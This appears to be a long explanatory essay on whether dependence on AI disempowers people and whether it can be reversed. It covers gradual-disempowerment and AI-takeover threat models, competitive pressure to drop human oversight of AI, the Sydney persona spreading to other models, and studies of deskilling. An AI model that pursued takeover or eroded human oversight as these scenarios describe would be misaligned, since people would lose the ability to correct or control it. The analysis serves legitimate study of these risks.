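# Dependence on AI: whether it disempowers people and whether it can be reversed

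## What does it mean to depend on AI, and when is that disempowerment?

People and institutions depend on artificial intelligence (AI) when removing an AI system would cause them serious harm because no working substitute is ready. A hospital may depend on software that reads its scans, a food distributor on software that plans its deliveries, and a person on a chatbot they consult before every decision. People who depend on AI may lose power over their work, their institutions and, in the extreme, their livelihood. They may also be unable to stop depending on it. Writers often treat dependence, loss of power and irreversibility as one problem, which causes much confusion, because people can depend on a system without losing power through it and can lose power through a system they have never used.

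### If the system stopped tomorrow

We can tell dependence from ordinary use by asking what would happen if the AI system stopped working tomorrow. A lawyer who polishes letters with a chatbot would send rougher letters, so she is only using it. A law firm that has an AI do the first reading of every contract relies on it. Without it, junior lawyers would go back to reading contracts, and the work would get done, but more slowly and at greater expense. The firm depends on the system if it no longer employs anyone who can read a contract unaided and its clients would lose money while it looked for such people. It may use the AI no more than before, but it now lacks a fallback, meaning people, tools and procedures that can do the work without the AI.

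Dependence is sometimes defined more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, defines it as functional, repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time. That describes a habit, which becomes dependence in the stricter sense only once the person can no longer manage without the tool. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, comes closer to the stricter sense. It describes a group of users who consult the AI compulsively about work, health and parenting, dismiss other support, and show acute distress about the AI being unavailable.

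Overreliance is different from dependence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies the term to people who trust an AI without adequate checking, for instance by following a wrong recommendation they should have questioned. People can overrely on a system they could stop using tomorrow. They can also depend on a system without overrelying on it, as an intensive care unit depends on its ventilators even when nurses watch them closely.

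In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on how British financial firms keep their services running, Shelby (2026) counts human staff as a fallback for AI only if the firm still employs them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". In one of Shelby's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre as backup. Losing the assistant is only a nuisance as long as the centre can absorb all the calls. But managers may see that the centre gets few calls and cut it, and the firm's records may not show that the fallback has gone.

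Imagining a sudden stop is also a slightly too lenient test of dependence, because everybody would notice one. Shelby points out that an AI model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, because its customers have changed or the supplier has altered the model. A firm in that position needs both a fallback and a way of knowing when to use it.

### A claims office tries to go back

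A hypothetical insurance office has 100 claims clerks, who each settle 200 claims a month and so keep up with the 20,000 that arrive. The insurer buys an AI system to settle the claims, and it keeps ten clerks to check the system's output. Some years later the insurer has to stop using the system, perhaps because a court forbids it.

Suppose that hiring takes three months and training another six, that a trainee settles nothing until the training ends, and that one experienced clerk can train three people at a time. Former clerks need two months to come back and refresh their memory. Fifty would return after one year, 25 after three years and none after five. One of the ten checkers leaves each year, and the replacement, who has only ever checked the system's output, would have to train like any recruit.

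| System goes after | Clerks still able to settle claims | Former clerks who return | People to train | Months to full strength | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 50 | 41 | 9 | 93,800 claims |
| 3 years | 7 | 25 | 68 | 9 | 132,400 claims |
| 5 years | 5 | 0 | 95 | 21 | 291,000 claims |

Each missing clerk adds 200 claims a month to the backlog. The longer the office has been automated, the larger the backlog becomes. Up to the third year, this is because fewer former clerks come back. By the fifth year, the backlog is more than twice as large as in the third because the office has too few experienced clerks to train the others. Five experienced clerks can train only 15 people in the first round, which ends in month nine. Those 20 then train 60 more by month 15, and the last 20 people finish training in month 21.

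Even at full strength, the 100 clerks can only keep pace with new claims, so the backlog remains. If they all work ten per cent overtime, they clear 2,000 old claims a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog from a withdrawal after one year, and about twelve years to clear the backlog from a withdrawal after five.

A system's exit cost is the money, time and harm involved in ceasing to use it. Here that means wages, training, overtime, and claimants who wait months for money they are owed. The figures are made up, and they leave out dropouts and the time that teaching takes from a clerk's own work, both of which would make stopping harder. They also leave out some ways to cope, since an office in real trouble would borrow staff from other insurers or pay small claims unchecked. Different assumptions would move the jump to an earlier or later year, but some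 such jump is likely wherever only people who can do a job can teach it.

### When dependence becomes a loss of power

When an AI system is hard to leave, its supplier has more power over the user. The sociologist Richard Emerson stated the general rule in 1962 that one party has more power over another when the other depends more on what it controls and has fewer alternatives. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies this rule to AI assistants. If leaving would cost the insurer £30 million, its supplier can add almost that much to the bill before the insurer would save money by switching. The supplier can add very little if a rival could take over within a month at little expense. A private user may find it hard to leave because they cannot take an assistant's memory of years of conversations to a competitor.

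An overcharged customer still has a good deal of power, however. Disempowerment means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies could reach this state in small steps as AI replaces human work, and it distinguishes a relative form from an absolute one. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even get richer, while their influence over the economy shrinks. They might live on dividends or a basic income as AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for example because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. The relative form is harder to notice because growth and incomes can both look excellent while it happens.

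The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, classifies disempowerment differently. The paper is about AI systems that seize power, but its categories are useful more widely. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation deprives people of the means to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement deprives humanity of its influence over the direction of civilisation. The prosperous population that Kulveit and colleagues imagine would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales also borrows an example of power that disempowers nobody: a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

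Electricity shows how far dependence can go without disempowerment. If the grid failed tomorrow and stayed down, water pumps and hospitals would stop working and refrigerated food would spoil within days, and no country has a substitute ready. People in rich countries depend on electricity completely, but they did not lose their influence by connecting their houses. The grid makes no decisions for them, it needs a large human workforce, and voters and regulators can change how companies run it and what they charge. Electricity becomes an instrument of power when one party controls the supply and the users have no alternative, as when an army cuts off a besieged town.

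People can also lose power without depending on AI. In the invented insurance office, the 90 clerks who lost their jobs have lost bargaining power, but they do not depend on the AI system at all and would be in demand again if it vanished. The insurer, which depends heavily on the system, may have as much influence as ever.

Unlike electricity, AI can take over people's decisions, and opinions differ on what that does to them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that served their interests faithfully. Once it decided better than they did, insisting on their own choices would only bring worse results, and humanity would live as if under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to. Krook holds that no reward could make up for this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and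 Sienicki, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action, as long as they can in practice challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangement. Krook's analogy somewhat supports this second view, since a court that appoints a conservator can also end the conservatorship, and the arrangement would be far more frightening if no one could end it.

### What counts as being able to go back

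A change counts as reversible here only if undoing it is technically possible, affordable in the time available, and politically achievable.

The claims office passes the technical test even after five years, because five clerks still know the job and can teach it. Had all of them left, the office would have had to reconstruct the work from manuals, which seldom contain everything a good clerk knows. Whether the office can return to human work soon enough depends on who is waiting. Twenty-one months might be bearable for someone disputing a claim over a dented car but ruinous for a family whose house has burnt down, and a hospital ward may have only minutes. Politics can block a return even when it is technically possible and fast enough. If rival insurers keep their AI and settle claims at a tenth of the cost, an insurer that rehires 90 clerks will lose customers, and its board may prefer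 to lobby against the court's ruling. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of a similar outcome for a whole society, which would keep formal authority over AI but lose effective influence.

They also caution against calling a loss "irreversible" just because a society has not recovered by a certain date, since it may still recover later. Calling the loss permanent requires explaining why recovery would remain impossible. For the claims office after five years, a return would be slow and very expensive, but that doesn't make it impossible.

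How hard it is to end a dependence also depends on whether people want to change supplier or do without AI. Shelby calls an AI component "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method without intolerable disruption, and "irreducible" if no fallback exists. After five years, the claims office might move to a rival's AI in a few weeks, while a return to human clerks would take 21 months. Shelby sensibly recommends building software so that one model can replace another behind the same interface, but this doesn't keep clerks in practice.

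Having a second supplier doesn't help when all suppliers share the same problem. Shelby notes that many firms build on the same few models, which run on even more concentrated infrastructure, so one flaw can affect a whole sector at once. A second supplier also doesn't help a society that has decided it wants people to make certain decisions again.

### An old worry

The fear of being unable to go back is much older than AI. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which predicted, at least half in jest, that machines would come to rule people and treat them kindly on the whole, much as people treat horses and dogs. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, and wrote that if anyone called this impossible, that "at once proves that the mischief is already done". But people can be unable to give something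 up without being ruled by it. Billions would starve without farming, yet that doesn't make people slaves to the plough. Butler's better point is that machines needed people to build, feed and mend them, so each side depended on the other. People would lose that security if machines learned to reproduce without them.

E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes how a fallback can disappear. People live underground, and a vast Machine supplies all their needs. They abolish the respirators that would let them visit the surface, since hardly anyone sees a reason to go. The Machine's masters left full directions before they died, but their successors each learned only a portion, so nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain and then get used to it. Then the repair apparatus itself needs repair. At the end, some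 of the crowd in the tunnels scream for respirators. The story is fiction, not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how people can give up their fallback long before a failure, for reasons that look good at the time.

The best-known modern version of this worry appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), a manifesto by Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs. The Washington Post printed it after he threatened to kill again. Kaczynski argued that humanity might drift into such dependence on machines that it had no practical choice except to accept their decisions, without either handing them power on purpose or having it seized. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide" (quoted in Fulano, *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reproduced the passage in his essay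 "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, which brought it to people who would not have read the manifesto. Joy shared the worry but did not want to destroy technology; *The Invisible Future*, a published reply, calls him "clearly no Luddite".

Fulano objects that people already depend on machines in this way, and that Kaczynski himself advocated the suicide he warned of. Kaczynski's argument also overlooks that people who cannot switch a system off may still be able to steer it, as they do with electricity. His conclusion follows only if they lose that ability too.

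### How widely people use AI

Shelby writes that by July 2026 AI had moved from pilot projects into production across British finance. The supporting figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. Around three quarters of firms were already using AI and a further tenth planned to adopt it within three years, which would bring the total to roughly 85 per cent by late 2027. Most of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. These figures cover only one country's financial firms, and they measure use without distinguishing firms that could easily stop using AI from firms that couldn't operate without it.

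## Why would depending on AI cost people their power?

People in rich countries kept their influence when they came to depend on electricity, partly because the grid and everything plugged into it still needed people to run them. AI may remove that protection because it can take over the work itself, including much of the thinking. Kulveit and colleagues base their case for gradual disempowerment on this difference. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Once AI can do the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. This can happen if managers, ministers and customers just keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, even if no AI rebels, lies or plots with other AIs.

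### What people gain from being needed

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and most of the buying. A café serves a teacher because she has money, and she has money because a school needs someone to teach. If an AI taught her classes, the café would have no reason to serve her until she found another income.

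Kulveit and colleagues distinguish built-in incentives like these from the ways people steer institutions on purpose, such as voting, striking and boycotting. Governments have built-in incentives too. One funded by income tax does better if its citizens are healthy and educated. A dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. AI weakens both kinds of protection. A strike achieves little against an employer who can run the business without the strikers, and a ruler with an automated army doesn't have to worry about refusals.

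Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, accepts and praises the point that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful one going even if it ruined the people who believed it. A mild precedent is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even other companies' models could adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

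Being needed has never guaranteed decent treatment, as slavery shows. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that largely agrees with the paper, points out that many dictatorships have treated people terribly while depending on their work. It also questions whether paying taxes gives citizens much say, and argues that what matters is their ability to stop working or revolt. The argument still holds, because it only requires that dependence on people limits how badly institutions can treat them. Nobody has seen what happens without that limit, since no society has yet managed without human work, though states that live on oil revenue come closest.

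### Why people would give up the work

Suppose one haulage firm has its managers approve every route and price, while its rival lets an AI decide in seconds. If the AI decides at least as well, the cautious firm loses customers until it copies its rival or closes. AI labour is also easier to expand than human labour, because a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas every new expert needs years of training. Taxes and regulation also favour AI, because employers owe people a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe almost nothing comparable for AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, and some rulers would welcome officials who never take bribes or build a following of their own.

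A rule that binds every competitor can relieve this pressure. Airlines don't lose business by flying large passenger jets with two pilots, because their competitors have to do it too. Such rules work less well across borders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

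People may also stop learning a job before AI can do it, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training as a structural engineer would cost a student £80,000 in fees and lost wages, and would raise her pay by £10,000 a year. Over a thirty-year career she would gain £300,000, far more than the training cost. But if she expects AI to take over the job six years after she qualifies, she would expect to gain only £60,000 and lose money by training. Employers make a similar calculation about juniors, who often cost more than they produce in their first years. If enough students and employers reason like this, the profession runs short of people, and its clients have to rely on AI even if it is not as good as expected.

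The forecast thus helps bring about what it predicts, and can do so even if it overestimates AI. If the AI disappointed, though, the few remaining engineers could charge a great deal, and high pay would draw students back. The shortage would still last at least as long as it takes to train them, and longer if too few experienced people remained to teach, as happened in the claims office after five years.

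### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can work against people as easily as it can protect them. If the economy stopped serving people, voters could have the state tax AI companies and share out the money. But AI companies could also use their profits to oppose any rule that would slow the replacement of workers, much as tobacco companies spent theirs for decades on swaying governments and public attitudes. The AI companies would then have even larger profits to spend on the next campaign.

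Measures that protect people in one way can weaken them in another, or "shift the burden", in the paper's terms. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a comfortable income. Nobody is poor, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and they depend on its payments. A government that once feared a general strike could threaten to stop paying people who protest. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made media gains more control over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct power over the state would guard against that, but it would also make it easier for whoever shapes public opinion to control the state.

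Living on public money does not by itself make people powerless. State pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still depends on their children's work and on human soldiers and police. That is a fair answer, but it means their argument requires several protections to fail together, which is less likely than the failure of any one of them, though much harder to repair.

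### Which steps would make the loss permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible", but most steps in their argument do not show this. Workers replaced by AI lose bargaining power, but they would regain it if employers had to give up the AI. Competitive pressure makes it hard for any firm or country to go back alone, but they might still be able to go back together. Anticipatory disinvestment makes a return slow and expensive.

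The argument that people would lose power permanently rests on the steps that take away their means of reversing the others. Those who profit from AI gain influence over the laws that could restrict it, and people who live on state payments risk their livelihood when they oppose the state. Automated security forces would probably matter most. Tyrannies have fallen because soldiers refused orders or because the regime could no longer feed and motivate the people it relied on. A state that used AI to staff, supply and defend itself might not have these weaknesses.

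But such a state would need AI that can do almost everything, including the physical work of mending power stations and making chips. If it still needed a few thousand human technicians, they could bargain. In 2024, Bales argued similarly about sudden AI takeovers, saying that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI and that the case for expecting such AI was speculative. This is less reassuring now because AI has become much more capable since then.

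Workers might get little warning from their wages before they lose most of their bargaining power. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over one task after another until none remain for people. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could be earning more than ever shortly before the loss.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* distinguishes the moment when people die out from an earlier moment when they can no longer prevent it. The commentary quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected the earlier moment within one to five years and extinction in ten to twenty. It says the earlier moment may already have come when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its downloadable model R1, because humanity may have no way out left "that it is plausibly willing to take". That standard excludes ways out that people could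 take but refuse to, so this irreversibility is political and lasts only as long as people keep refusing.

### When the AI stops

The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from AI that keeps working. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on "AI Lock-In", Kim, Lee and colleagues worry more about AI that becomes unavailable or that someone tampers with. They define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently, and that leaves whole systems vulnerable when the AI fails. This is closer to dependence than to lock-in, which usually means a state that is very likely to persist.

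Kim and colleagues see the problem already emerging at the individual, societal and national levels, from fading personal skills to the possible failure of a country's infrastructure. They expect service disruptions or geopolitical conflict to make it much worse. A country whose ports and hospitals run on another country's AI may have to give way in a dispute over fishing rights, because the other country can cut off the service. A freelancer who can no longer work without one company's assistant is in a similar position.

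This route to disempowerment requires far less capable AI than the route Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country can become vulnerable while people still do most of its work, if it no longer has an alternative to AI in a few critical areas. This dependence is also easier to reverse, because governments usually understand the danger of relying on a rival and are used to paying for national security. An embargo would end the dependence, though it might do terrible harm first. Kim and colleagues want people to prepare before the dependence becomes entrenched.

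### Losing power to good advice

Krook fears a loss of autonomy that could happen without any competitor or foreign supplier. Krook assumes that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks, and that people will hand it more and more decisions because it would be illogical not to. Institutions will then favour the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Driving shows how people might come to defer to AI. Krook cites a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Such figures are a strong argument for people to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that prioritizes preventing harm so heavily that it refuses to take its owner to their best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. If AI became equally good at medicine, law and matchmaking, it would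 be hard to say where people should stop deferring to it.

But this argument is in tension with Krook's own claim that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy, which would make it logical for people to keep deciding for themselves and accept worse results. Krook also suggests that people may give in because they are tired, lazy or overwhelmed. That is more believable, but people can recognise and resist this weakness at least some of the time. The assumption about institutions matters more, since a person who wants to drive can't do much if no insurer will cover her. Whether she can drive again depends on whether people still have influence over insurers and the laws they work under.

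Krook illustrates what such a life would feel like with the example of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Krook takes those thirteen years as a hint of how long humanity might need to recover its skills and its voice. But Spears was held back by lacking the legal right to run her own affairs, not by lost skills, since she went on touring during the conservatorship. A court could restore that right, and humanity would have to set up its own equivalent of that court before handing over its decisions.

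### Would a faithful adviser raise the alarm?

Krook fears even AI that serves people faithfully, whereas some critics of Kulveit and colleagues see faithful AI as the remedy. In an online discussion of their paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others argued that an AI that truly served a person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem of disempowerment on their behalf. A shareholder could ask her AI whether a planned reorganisation would make her lose control of the company, and vote against it if so. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, called this an obvious objection and admitted that the paper had not directly addressed it.

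Duvenaud replies that even perfectly faithful advisers may fail to solve problems that require many parties to act together. For example, two rival banks might each make £10 million a year while people oversee their AI. If one bank drops the oversight, it makes £15 million and the other makes £2 million. If both drop it, they make £6 million each. Each bank therefore earns more by dropping oversight whatever its rival does, and an honest adviser would have to admit this. A good adviser would also point out that both banks would be better off agreeing to keep oversight than both dropping it, as long as enforcing the agreement cost each bank less than £4 million a year.

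Duvenaud also thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate, a difficulty he calls a tax on coordination. If the tax is low, "we might be fine". If it is high, people might fall into the trap even though they understand exactly what it is. Duvenaud isn't sure whether coordination problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Countries in an arms race might negotiate an end to it if each had a brilliant AI diplomat. Or the diplomats might race to commit themselves to threats first, and the weaker ones might refuse any deal for fear that it would leave them powerless later.

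AI should make some agreements easier, since much of the work lies in checking that everyone complies. Two banks under one regulator could probably make such an agreement. An agreement among all countries would be harder, because it has to hold even when one of them could gain a great deal by leaving.

### Owners, voters and the powerful few

Another objection is that people will own the AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen, though this is an opponent's summary. The objection has some force, because shareholders today often know very little about what their companies do, yet they collect dividends and can vote out the board. Citizens without shares could still vote for a government that taxes AI companies.

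The commentary responds by adding an assumption the paper had left unstated, that owners will let their AI act more and more independently because those who insist on control will lose to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that a strong starting position can fade, as when England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Voters might keep their elections while politicians came to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

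Duvenaud uses an analogy to explain how owners could lose what they have. Monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city where people make all the important decisions. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. But the representatives can't always create as much wealth as people who work for themselves, so they become few and weak. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

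Duvenaud invites people to say where the analogy fails, and the index funds seem to be the weak point. A monkey whose fund held a share of every business in the city would grow richer about as fast as the city did, if it reinvested most of the gains and the city respected its property. It would go broke only if it spent too much, the fund missed the fastest-growing businesses, or the government taxed the money away. Ownership could therefore protect people for a long time, but only those who own a lot and whose state upholds their rights.

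Because many people own almost nothing, some critics think AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. Duvenaud grants that the paper perhaps should have covered deliberate power grabs, but adds that when change is slow, they are hard to tell from ordinary competition, such as starting a company or a political party.

The critics are probably right about the earlier stages, when owners still control their AI. The difference would be small for people outside the ruling group, because they would lose their influence either way. It matters more for whether dependence could be reversed, because a few powerful people could order a return to human work, although they would have less reason to want it than anyone else. They would also grow old, quarrel and need successors, and in the past this has given rulers' subjects a chance to gain influence.

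Not everyone thinks a loss of human power would be bad. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett asked whether it might be a good thing if it came gradually and peacefully. The aristocracy also lost influence through economic growth, and people generally don't regard that as a misfortune. Duvenaud responded to a similar proposal, that people should count AIs as persons and so worry less about sharing control with them, by asking "If so, can I have all your stuff?" His point was that AIs in control may not care about people in return. The aristocrats lost their privileges to other humans, in a society that was extending rights to people in general. Humanity would have to hope that AI treated it similarly, because it would no longer have the power to insist.

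## Do people lose skills when AI does the work, and do the skills come back?

People can take work back from AI only if somebody still knows how to do it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explained why automation tends to wear this knowledge away. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they understand well and leave the rest to a human operator. In a chemical plant, for example, a computer runs the process on ordinary days, and the operator takes over when something happens that the computer can't handle. The operator is left with the hardest part of the job, without the regular practice that running the plant used to provide. Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

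Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The older operators risk deskilling, or losing a skill through lack of practice, while the younger ones risk never-skilling, or failing to acquire it because a machine did the work while they were training. A deskilled person can draw on what they once learned and may still be able to teach, but a never-skilled person has to start from the beginning and needs a teacher.

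### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4 per cent in the 795 examinations they did in the three months before, and 22.4 per cent in the 648 they did without AI in the three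 months after.

That would be a large loss for such experienced people, but the use of AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, nearly twice as many as in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the examination.

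Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was only 25.3 per cent, lower than before the centres had any AI. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else about those months lowered the rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

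Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients, so using the AI apparently had little lasting effect on their skill. But the study had only six experienced doctors, and its margin of error includes a fall in their rate to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result.

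Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked 53 doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors developed the AI system. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since the Polish study included none.

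A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the study's data, doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors working with it. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor could keep a high detection rate while getting worse at the skill the rate is supposed to measure. However, the centre didn't assign patients at random, so sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI even though the researchers matched the two groups.

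Together, these studies make rapid deskilling among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish study did alone. But they provide little evidence about what would happen if a hospital used AI for every patient for ten years, because the Polish and Japanese doctors kept practising without it and the Norwegian doctors each used it for at most a few hundred examinations.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. The accountants had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This is much closer to what people fear from AI than three months of worse performance in a clinic, but the study covers one group of accountants and an older kind of software.

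### Forgetting or not trying

A doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, particularly if she still does almost half of her examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully can start again, perhaps within days, without the retraining she would need if she had forgotten.

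*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments. In the first, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of them could ask an AI assistant that had all the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. People who had had the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and skipped more of them.

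Part of that gap probably came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could reach that threshold with the AI's help but not without it. In the second experiment, which had a final sample of 585 people, they tested everyone beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be chance.

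Most people with the AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They did worst afterwards, solving 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as people who had never had the AI. The answer and hint groups had scored about equally in the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

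Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of those with AI had not. Participants' pay also didn't depend on getting answers right. The experiments show that people miss out on practice when AI gives them answers, and may make less effort afterwards. They can't show whether months of using AI this way would do lasting harm.

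*Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 54 people, mostly students, wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. Some still showed weaker connectivity when they later wrote without ChatGPT. The researchers interpreted this as lower engagement, which is plausible, but we can't tell from it whether anyone had become a worse writer.

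Even a temporary loss of skill can matter a great deal to someone who suddenly has to work without AI, such as a pilot whose autopilot fails during an approach.

### Learners who let AI do the exercise

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger because researchers have tested it in randomised trials and the mechanism is simple. People learn many skills by struggling with problems, and AI can remove that struggle.

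*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, on topics that made up about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another could also use GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, and a third had a tutor version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of full answers. When the students later had to work without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The trial covered only one school and a few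 weeks' material, and we can't tell from it whether the students had caught up a year later.

Working programmers have a similar problem when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The assistant users hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so a bias towards this result seems unlikely.

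How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter even more than whether they had it. Seven people asked it only about concepts and solved their errors themselves, and they averaged 65 per cent. Four who let it write all the code averaged 39 per cent. Four others kept asking it to fix or check their work. They averaged 24 per cent and were the slowest of all. This is weak evidence, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. But the Turkish trial and the fraction experiments also suggest that people can learn with AI as long as they do the thinking themselves.

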